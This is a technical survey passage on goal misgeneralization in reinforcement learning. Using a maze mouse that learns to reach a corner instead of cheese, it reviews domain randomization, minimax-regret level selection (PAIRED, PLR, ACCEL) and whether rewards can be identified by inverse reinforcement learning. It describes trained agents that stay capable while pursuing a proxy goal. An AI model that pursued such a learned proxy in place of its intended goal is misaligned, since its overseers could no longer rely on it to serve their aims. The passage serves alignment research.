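Both theorems take the goal as given. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer knows the utility function, and Richens and colleagues assume that the agent competently pursues whatever goal the instruction states. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model of the world, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and a goal. If the observer assumes only that the agent acts well given its own beliefs about the environment, their method recovers those beliefs, whether or not they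 are true.

An observer who assumes the wrong goal can infer the wrong beliefs. A mouse that switches rooms at $q=0.625$ might value both rooms' cheese equally and believe that the lever works with probability 0.8. It might also value cheese in the left room 1.5 times as much and believe that the probability is 0.64. The observer could tell these cases apart by placing the cheese directly, with known probabilities, but that would test the mouse's goal, which the theorem takes as given. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do after a shift when its utility is known but its model isn't.

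Assuming low regret on the intended reward also rules out goal misgeneralization. A mouse that earns nearly the maximum intended reward wherever the cheese is placed can't be a corner-seeker. A corner-seeking mouse can still have low regret for its own goal, and the theorem then implies that it has a good model of whatever affects reaching the corner. This might include the walls and doors but not the cheese, which doesn't affect that goal. A more accurate model would make such a mouse better at getting to the corner.

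## Training on diverse and adversarial environments

A designer who can generate new mazes can include some in which running to the corner earns nothing, most simply by placing the cheese at random in a small share of the mazes. If each maze is distinguishing with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one of $n$ mazes is distinguishing is $1-0.999^n$, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 mazes.

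However, a policy can encounter many distinguishing mazes without learning from them. In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a training run covered about 1.6 million mazes, so if one in a thousand had the cheese away from the corner, an agent saw about 1,600 of them. Yet agents trained on random mazes kept running to the corner until the share of such mazes reached about 10%. If finding the cheese yields a return of 0.914, learning to find it in one more maze in a thousand raises the average return by only 0.0009. The agents also learned from batches of 256 mazes, and with one distinguishing maze in a thousand, about 77% of batches would contain none.

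### Guarantees for domain randomization

Domain randomization is training on randomly varied simulations. Engineers use it to prepare robots for the real world, which no simulator matches exactly, by varying properties such as friction. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves conditions under which it works. The paper models the simulator as a set of $M$ Markov decision processes, one of which is the real world. Each training episode uses one process drawn at random, and the policy isn't told which. The policy can remember what has happened so far in the episode, and training finds the policy with the highest average return. The sim-to-real gap is that policy's regret in the real world.

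For episodes of $H$ steps, the gap is at most proportional to

$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

where $D$ limits the expected number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, making episodes 100 times longer makes the bound on the total loss only 10 times larger, so the bound on the loss per step falls to a tenth. A robot can use the start of an episode to find out how slippery the floor is and then act accordingly. Without memory it couldn't adapt, and without a limit on $D$ an early mistake might be irreversible. In either case, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$.

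One step of the proof also applies to goal misgeneralization. Suppose some policy has regret at most $c$ in every simulation. The policy with the best average return then has average regret at most $c$. At worst, all its regret falls in one simulation, which has probability $1/M$, so its regret there is at most $Mc$. In the maze, the mouse can see the whole level, so some policy has zero regret in every maze and $c=0$. A policy that exactly maximizes the average return therefore has zero regret in every maze that has positive probability, however small.

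This result depends on exact optimization. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, the regret in a type of maze that occurs with probability $p$ is only guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon/p$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $p=0.001$, this bound is 10, which is uninformative because regret in the maze never exceeds 1.

When there are infinitely many simulations, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulation close to the real world. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticizes how quickly the bound grows with the number of simulations, and studies an alternative that fits the training distribution to recorded data from the real environment. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a proof that this method is statistically consistent. The method would help in the maze if the recordings showed cheese away from the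 corner.

A simulator that is close to reality may not be enough when the policy must respect a strict limit. Suppose a robot may use an action only if it fails at most 10% of the time. If the action fails 9.9% of the time in every simulation but 10.1% of the time in reality, training will allow an action that breaks the limit. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which this kind of violation occurs however close the simulations are to the real environment.

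### A limited number of training levels

A policy usually trains on a limited number of levels and then faces new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this creates hidden uncertainty even when the agent can see everything. In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map of where the otters are. Training favours the map because the robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

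To formalize this, they start with a prior distribution over Markov decision processes and update it on the training data $\mathcal D$. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big]$$

They call the problem of maximizing this the epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can't see the full state. Here, the hidden part is which of the remaining possibilities is true.

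Suppose the cheese was always in the corner in training, and the data leave "reward at the cheese" and "reward at the corner" equally likely. In a new maze, the corner is six steps from the start and the cheese is ten steps from both. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there has an expected return of about 0.48, and one that goes only to the cheese has about 0.46. A mouse that doesn't know which goal is right can still get an expected return of about 0.91 by trying the corner first and going on to the cheese if the episode hasn't ended.

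Ordinary training gives no incentive to learn such a strategy, because one fixed choice is best in every training maze. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an agent that had to guess the label of a picture of clothing and lost a point for each wrong guess until it guessed correctly. When the trained agent's first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess.

If a picture has an 80% chance of one label and a 20% chance of another, an agent that tries the more likely label first and then the other loses 0.2 points on average. An agent without memory does best by choosing at random, giving the more likely label with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and it loses 0.8 points on average. An agent that always gives the more likely label never finishes a fifth of such pictures.

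Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on different random resamples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from the combined policy. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP did better on new levels than a standard algorithm in three of four video games and about as well in the fourth. These tests used new levels from the training distribution, so they don't show that LEEP would hedge between two goals that every training level rewards equally.

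### Choosing levels by regret

Instead of drawing mazes at random, the designer can have an adversary choose the ones in which the current policy has the most regret. The policy then tries to make even that regret small. This objective is called minimax expected regret:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

The adversary can choose any distribution $\Lambda$ over levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects three ways of choosing levels with older rules for making decisions under ignorance. Random levels correspond to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, levels with the lowest return to Wald's maximin principle, and levels with the highest regret to Savage's minimax regret.

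Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99.8% of mazes, elsewhere in 0.1%, and walled off in the remaining 0.1%. Reaching it is always worth 0.9.

| Policy | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek the cheese | 0.8991 | 0 | 0 |
| Seek the corner | 0.8982 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The average return is nearly the same for the first two policies. The worst return is the same for all of them, because no mouse can reach cheese that is walled off. Only the worst regret is clearly lower for the policy that seeks the cheese.

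Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that training on the lowest-return levels fails in practice. In most runs, about 80% of the mazes the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

### Theorem 2

Theorem 1 showed that a policy with a nearly optimal average return can pursue a proxy goal in deployment. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that near-optimal minimax regret rules this out. If a policy can see which level it is in, and its worst-case expected regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then it loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any deployment distribution over the same levels. The proof has three steps:

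1. A policy that sees its level can combine the best behaviour for each level. Some policy therefore has zero regret everywhere, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution the adversary could choose.
3. The deployment distribution is one of these, so the policy's regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

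The bound doesn't depend on how rare distinguishing levels were in training. With a tolerance of 0.02, a policy can lose at most 0.02 in deployment under Theorem 2, compared with more than 0.72 under Theorem 1. This holds even for a single maze, because the adversary could choose that maze every time. Conversely, any policy that loses at most $\varepsilon$ under every possible distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum.

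The theorem limits how badly a policy can behave, but it doesn't always identify the policy's goal. A mouse that seeks yellow objects also has zero regret if the cheese is the only yellow object the adversary can add. The theorem then wouldn't apply to a deployment maze with a yellow gem, because that maze would be outside the training space.

The reward must also be correct in rare levels. Suppose a faulty sensor gives the reward at the corner in one unusual maze where the cheese is elsewhere. A cheese-seeking mouse would appear to have high regret there, so the adversary would keep choosing that maze and train the mouse to go to its corner. Random sampling would rarely have chosen the maze, so the error would have had little effect on training.

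The adversary doesn't have to find the distribution with the highest regret. If it always finds one whose regret is within $\eta$ of the maximum, the loss in deployment is at most $\varepsilon+\eta$. But an adversary that never finds mazes with the cheese away from the corner could miss a regret of 0.9, which would make the guarantee useless. A 13-by-13 grid has more than $10^{50}$ possible wall layouts, so searching thoroughly is difficult. The guarantee therefore depends on how the network generalizes to mazes that training never visits.

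### Algorithms that estimate regret

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return in each level, which designers usually don't know. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second agent. An adversary builds a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

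If the maze is impossible, both agents earn zero and the adversary gains nothing, so it has an incentive to build mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't. This works only if the antagonist's reward shows what is achievable in the maze. For example, if both agents have learned to run to the corner, the estimated regret is zero even when the cheese is somewhere else.

Later algorithms keep a collection of high-regret levels instead of training a network to build them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two:

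- **Robust prioritized level replay (PLR).** The algorithm generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from this collection.
- **ACCEL.** The algorithm also makes small changes to levels in the collection, such as moving walls, and keeps the new versions if the agent's regret in them is high.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't move the cheese out of the corner, so the algorithm had to encounter a distinguishing maze by chance before it could fill its collection with variants of that maze.

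The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate is the highest return an agent has earned in a level minus the current policy's average return. The oracle estimate replaces the highest observed return with the true maximum, which a separate program calculates.

### Three tests in grid worlds

Besides the familiar maze, the researchers built two others. In one, the mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese, which was usually on a dish. In the other, it collected keys and was rewarded for opening chests with them. Most training levels of this maze had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. Distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so most of the keys were useless.

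The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, and included runs at 0% and 100%. The agents were then tested on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Proxy goal | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Failed until the share was about 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
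| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Succeeded from about 1% | Succeeded at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | Failed until the share was about 10% | ACCEL with the oracle succeeded at low shares; with the practical estimate it did worse than domain randomization |

ACCEL with the oracle was highly robust in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. The other regret-based methods failed when these levels were rare enough. At a share of zero, an adversary had no distinguishing levels to amplify unless it could create them. ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even then if its edits could change the position of the cheese or the numbers of keys and chests.

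In most of these failures, the agents remained capable, doing badly under the intended goal but well under the proxy, for example by reaching the corner efficiently. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some agents succeeded at most positions but failed at others, so average success could hide specific weaknesses.

The keys-and-chests result shows how a poor regret estimate can mislead the adversary. Suppose the mouse can open three chests in a level but has always opened exactly one. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but the practical estimate is 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that level. Chests were scarce in distinguishing levels, so agents were unlikely to discover the best return by chance.

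The regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time, because they had to test levels as well as train on them. But extra training alone doesn't seem to explain their advantage. In the dish task, domain randomization after 1,500 million steps was still less robust at the lowest shares than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

Inductive bias mattered too. The agents' input normally represented the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When both had one layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. Adding layers made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This is good evidence that choosing levels by regret can overcome a bias towards the proxy, at least in small mazes with a correct reward.

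Theorem 2 applies regardless of how training reached the policy. But existing methods often fall short of the minimax optimum, so earlier training could still influence the result. Brown and Young point out that modern AI systems are trained in several stages, and that researchers know comparatively little about how sequences of reinforcement-learning stages affect behaviour in new environments.

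### When the agent can't see the level

An agent that can't see which level it is in may be unable to avoid regret. Suppose that in some mazes the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, the mouse can open only one, and finding the cheese is worth 1. Whatever the mouse does, its regret is at least 0.5 for one of the two positions, and choosing a door at random achieves this minimum.

In other mazes, the cheese is in plain sight but away from the corner. If a mouse runs to the corner half the time in these mazes, its regret is 0.5, no higher than in the mazes with doors. It can therefore be minimax optimal even though it could easily do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the loss in deployment is at most $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the minimum worst-case regret minus the unavoidable regret under the deployment distribution. If all deployment mazes have the cheese in plain sight,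 $g=0.5-0=0.5$.

The same problem can stop training early, because the adversary keeps choosing the mazes with doors, where no further improvement is possible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter objective that selects only some of the minimax-optimal policies and continues to reward improvement in other levels. In its experiments, ordinary regret-based training stagnated while the paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such a refinement could repair their guarantee, but have not tested this.

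### Newer ways to choose levels

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) and *TRACED* (2025) both try to estimate regret more accurately. *TRACED* describes positive value loss, a common alternative to using the highest observed return. It averages the amounts by which results in an episode exceeded the agent's predictions. A corner-seeking mouse that correctly predicts a return of zero when the cheese is elsewhere would have a positive value loss of zero, despite its high regret.

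*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) chooses levels by learnability instead, favouring those that an agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. This avoids training on impossible levels. But a mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese elsewhere, so learnability would rank that maze no higher than an impossible one unless the mouse occasionally found the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach in relation to goal misgeneralization.

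In *COvolve* (2026), language models generate both the environments and the policies in a two-player game. This could let an adversary create situations that a designer hadn't thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding rare, high-regret situations, which would make their guarantee more useful. Their experiments with better adversaries in small mazes support this.

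## Recovering a reward function from behaviour

A designer may want to use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer from a trained agent's behaviour which goal it learned. Stuart Russell observed in 1998 that this problem has no unique solution. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that this is true even for an observer who knows the agent's optimal behaviour perfectly.

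No observation can rule out a constant reward. Another reward function that always fits the observed behaviour gives the agent 1 for whichever action it takes in each state and 0 for any other action. Under this second function, a mouse that walks ten squares to the cheese is trying to make those ten moves rather than to reach the cheese.

For rewards that depend only on the state, Andrew Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which ones make an observed policy $\pi$ optimal. As Amin and Singh restate their theorem, a reward vector $R$ does so if and only if, for every action $a$,

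$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge0$$

Here $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ contains those under the observed policy. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the value of each state under that policy. The condition therefore means that no other action leads to a next state with higher expected value.

Suppose there are two states, and an agent can stay where it is or switch. It switches from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. This behaviour is optimal exactly when $R(2)\ge R(1)$, so rewards of (0, 1), (0, 100) and (5, 5) all fit. To get a single answer, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, which is an assumption that goes beyond the observations.

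### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without affecting the optimal policies in any environment. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Summed over an endless episode, these extra terms cancel in pairs. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second subtracts the same amount after discounting. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does.

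Suppose the potential is 1 in the corner of a maze and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma=0.99$. The mouse then earns an extra 0.99 for entering the corner, but loses 0.01 for every step it stays there and 1 if it leaves. Whether it stays or leaves, the discounted losses exactly offset the bonus. The bonus therefore gives the mouse no reason to go to the corner, though someone reading the reward function might take it as proof that the mouse wants to be there.

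### One reward for every value function

An optimal agent's behaviour shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. Much of the theory therefore studies agents that choose randomly in a known way. An entropy-regularized agent maximizes its expected return plus $\lambda$ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. An observer with a long enough record can estimate the probability of each action in each state, but to infer the reward from them, the observer also has to know $\lambda$ and how the agent plans.

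Cao and colleagues prove exactly which rewards explain such a policy. Let $f(s,a)$ be the reward, $T(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $v(s)$ the value of state $s$ to the agent, including the entropy bonus. Three equations describe the agent's behaviour:

$$Q(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

$$v(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-v(s))/\lambda}$$

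Taking the logarithm of the equation for $\pi$ and substituting the equation for $Q$ gives

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Cao and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any value function $v$, exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy and $v$. The formula allows no more than one. To check that this reward works, we can substitute it into the equation for $Q$, which becomes $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Since the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ add up to 1, the equation for $v$ gives back the chosen value function. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, no other value function solves the equations.

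Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy determines only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves $n$ numbers free, one for the value of each state. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, the reward function has 400 numbers and the policy supplies 300, so 100 remain free.

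Economists had studied the same problem under another name, using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person adds a private random shock to the value of each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks have a standard distribution and $\lambda=1$, this person makes every choice with the same probability as an entropy-regularized agent, so the two cannot be distinguished from any record of their behaviour. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the classical result on what can be identified from such records.

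### Two rewards for the same policy

Suppose the two-state agent chooses "stay" and "switch" equally often in each state, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. The table shows the rewards the formula gives for two value functions.

| State and action | Flat reward, $v=(0,0)$ | Uneven reward, $v=(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| State 1, switch | −0.693 | −1.593 |
| State 2, stay | −0.693 | −0.593 |
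| State 2, switch | −0.693 | 0.307 |

Under the uneven reward, switching from state 1 gives 0.9 less reward than staying, but it leads to a state whose value is 1 higher, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The agent is therefore indifferent. In state 2, switching gives 0.9 more reward but leads to a state whose value is 1 lower, so the agent is indifferent there too. The uneven reward is the flat reward after potential shaping, with a potential of 0 for state 1 and −1 for state 2.

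Knowing the reward for one action in each state would be enough to determine the whole reward function. If the reward for staying is −0.693 in both states, the formula has only one solution, $v=(0,0)$, so the reward must be the flat one. Without such knowledge, an algorithm has to make an assumption. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume that the agent cares only about immediate rewards, which amounts to taking $v$ to be constant. In the example, these methods would always return the flat reward, even if the agent had the uneven one.

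### A second discount factor or environment

The two rewards lead to different behaviour if the discount factor is 0, meaning the agent ignores future rewards. An agent with the flat reward still chooses each action half the time, while an agent with the uneven reward stays in state 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.9})$, or about 71%.

The agent's choices at the two discount factors together determine the reward up to a constant, but neither set of choices is enough alone. With a discount factor of 0, the choices show how the two rewards within each state compare, but not how the rewards in state 1 compare with those in state 2. The choices at 0.9 add that comparison, because the agent then takes into account what it can earn in the state it moves to.

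A deadline can provide similar evidence. On its last step the agent has no future to consider, so if no terminal reward follows, it acts as if the discount factor were 0. Cao and colleagues extend a theorem by Kim and colleagues under which rewards can be identified from behaviour over a fixed number of steps, provided the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows any terminal reward. Two steps are enough to identify the rewards in the example.

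The observer could also change the environment, for example by making attempts to switch fail half the time while the discount factor stays at 0.9. Under the flat reward, the agent would still choose to stay and to switch equally often, while under the uneven reward it would choose to stay in state 1 about 52% of the time. This difference identifies the reward in principle, but it is so small that the observer would need about 2,400 choices in state 1 for it to exceed two standard errors, compared with about 23 with a discount factor of 0.

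Even this small difference depends on whether the agent is rewarded for attempting to switch or for arriving in state 2. The calculation assumes that an attempt to switch out of state 1 earns a reward of −1.593 whether or not it succeeds. If the agent instead receives −1.593 only when it arrives in state 2, and the usual −0.693 when the attempt fails, it will still make each choice half the time. The two reward functions then differ by potential shaping, so they produce the same behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor.

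Cao and colleagues assume, as does most work on multiple environments, that the reward depends only on the state and action. If two agents share such a reward but have different discount factors or environments, the formula for $f$ applies to both. Setting the two expressions equal gives a linear equation for every state and action, whose unknowns are the agents' value functions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if these equations determine the value functions up to constants.

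Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that is easy to check. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}&I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

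where $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments. There are $2n$ unknown values, and the rank is one less because behaviour never reveals the constant. Reducing the discount factor to 0 and making switches unreliable both give a rank of 3 in the two-state example, as required.

If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler. The differences between the first action's transition matrix and those of the other actions, stacked together, must have rank $n-1$, which means the actions must differ enough in where they lead. If "stay" and "switch" had the same effect, no pair of discount factors would help recover the reward.

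The observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make two identical environments look different enough to pass the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a stricter test that allows for the size of the estimation error.

### When one environment is enough, and when none are

If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, a single policy can identify it. In the two-state example, if the agent chooses both actions equally often, the states must have the same value, so the reward must be constant. The uneven reward is no longer a candidate because it differs between actions in the same state.

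There are exceptions. Suppose a mouse lives on a chequered floor and has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. It alternates between black and white squares whatever it does, so adding 1 to the reward for every black square and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the reward for every white one has no effect on its choices. If the mouse could also stay where it was, its behaviour would reveal the difference.

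At the other extreme, Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards remain unidentifiable however many experts the observer watches. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions. A bonus for sunny days raises every policy's return equally, so it never influences a decision. The same is true of a bonus that depends only on the cheese's position, if the mouse can't move the cheese. Not knowing about these bonuses would matter only if the agent gained some control over the weather or the cheese.

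An observer may not need the exact reward to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed experts gives the right policy in a new environment if and only if observing an expert there would rule out no more rewards. They tested this in a simulated grid with 400 states, where an uncontrollable wind pushed the agent around. No number of experts was enough to identify the reward, but after observing four, each under a different wind distribution, the researchers could use a recovered reward to train an agent that behaved optimally in other winds.

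Restricting the possible rewards can also help identify the true one. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. Once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the data determined all three weights exactly. These weights may be wrong if the reward also depends on a quantity missing from the list.

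### Experiments the observer designs

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can choose the environments. Suppose a mouse always walks to square $x$. It might also value square $y$, but less, and pass through it whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. The observer can build walls so that $x$ is eleven steps away and $y$ only four. If the mouse has a discount factor of 0.8 and now goes to $y$ and stays there, then $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7 \approx 21\%$ as much as $x$.

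With complete control over the transitions, the observer can measure every state's reward in very few experiments. The algorithm assumes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and it has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose which state in each pair to remain in. One experiment compares all the pairs and eliminates half the candidates for the best state. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst.
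2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying for certain and a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. Adjust $\alpha$ until the agent is almost indifferent. This places the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

Each experiment in the second stage tests all the remaining states at once and halves the uncertainty about each. For $d$ states and a precision of $\epsilon$, the number of experiments grows as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the others. The scale has no natural units, because an optimal agent behaves the same way if all its rewards double. By contrast, an entropy-regularized agent with a known $\lambda$ would make fewer mistakes if its rewards doubled.

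Real observers rarely have such control. They can put walls in a maze, for example, but can't make a step in one corner lead to the opposite corner. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh propose choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this greedy method does almost as well as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

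Experiments on mazes with 100 squares tested how much a single environment reveals about the reward function. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even with the best of many combinations of maze and selection rule, the largest error in the estimated rewards averaged more than 5.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Whether an unidentified reward is a problem depends on what the observer wants to do with it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group together all rewards that would produce the same data, and call the resulting division of the reward space an invariance partition. Each use of a reward, such as computing an optimal policy, also has a partition, which groups rewards that give the same result. The ambiguity is harmless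 for that use if rewards that produce the same data always give the same result.

The table compares several kinds of data from one environment, assuming an unlimited amount of each. A soft policy takes every action with nonzero probability, as an entropy-regularized agent does.

| What the observer learns | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal |
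| The soft policy in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and the rewards for impossible transitions |

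Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, because the pattern of mistakes shows how close the two options are. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, a judge prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns and $\beta$ measures the judge's reliability. If $\beta=1$, choosing the better trajectory 73% of the time implies a difference in return of 1, and choosing it 95% of the time implies a difference of about 3. A perfect judge would choose the better trajectory every time in both cases. The advantage depends on mistakes that follow this formula exactly, which real people's mistakes may not.

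Inferring a reward function from a soft policy leaves some ambiguity, but this is harmless if the aim is to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Neither potential shaping nor dividing an expected reward differently among possible next states changes which actions are best. The ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons can lead to the wrong action when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose every trajectory ends with cheese, a crumb or nothing, and a perfect judge ranks them in that order. This ranking doesn't show whether a 50% chance of cheese is better than a certain crumb.

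Using the reward in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose that switching always works where the observer watches the agent. The reward for trying to switch and failing then has no effect on the agent's behaviour, so it could be −1,000 or 1,000. If switching fails half the time in deployment, this unknown number gets half the weight in the action's expected reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the expected reward could be anything wherever the transition probabilities differ. Their result requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Rolland and colleagues assume that rewards don't depend on the next state, which is partly why their conclusions are more hopeful.

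If a mouse has only ever been in mazes with cheese in the corner, every transition in a maze with the cheese elsewhere is unreachable. Ambiguity about whether the mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese or the corner is therefore harmless only while the cheese stays in the corner.

Combining two kinds of data helps when each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues found that, within one environment, most of the data sources they studied leave similar ambiguities about the reward function. Observing the agent in several environments looks more promising than collecting another kind of feedback in the same one.

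### Choosing among the remaining rewards

Most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit the data and then treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose making the choice that does least badly in the worst case. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of rewards that fit, and let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The robust choice is the $x$ that achieves

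$$\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x)$$

This minimum measures how much damage the ambiguity could do. They call it the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use.

Suppose a designer wants a policy that serves the mouse's goal, and the two remaining candidates are a reward for reaching the cheese for the first time and a reward for reaching the corner for the first time. In the earlier maze, the corner is six steps from the start, and the cheese is ten steps from both. Visiting the corner and then the cheese loses at most 0.05. Choosing the order at random, with the corner first about 70% of the time, reduces the worst-case expected loss to about 0.04.

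If a door locks behind the mouse at the first place it reaches, the best available policy chooses almost at random and has a worst expected loss of about 0.47. The ambiguity would count as harmful in both mazes under the partition test of Skalse and colleagues, but measured by uninformativeness it is more than ten times as harmful in the maze with the door. The method needs no prior probabilities for the two rewards, unlike the approach of Ghosh and colleagues.

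When the designer needs a reward function rather than a policy, the robust choice may be one that doesn't fit the data. If the only rewards that fit are "cheese only" and "corner only", the reward closest to both gives equal weight to the cheese and the corner, so it doesn't fit. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this is counterintuitive, since the field has concentrated on finding a reward that fits.

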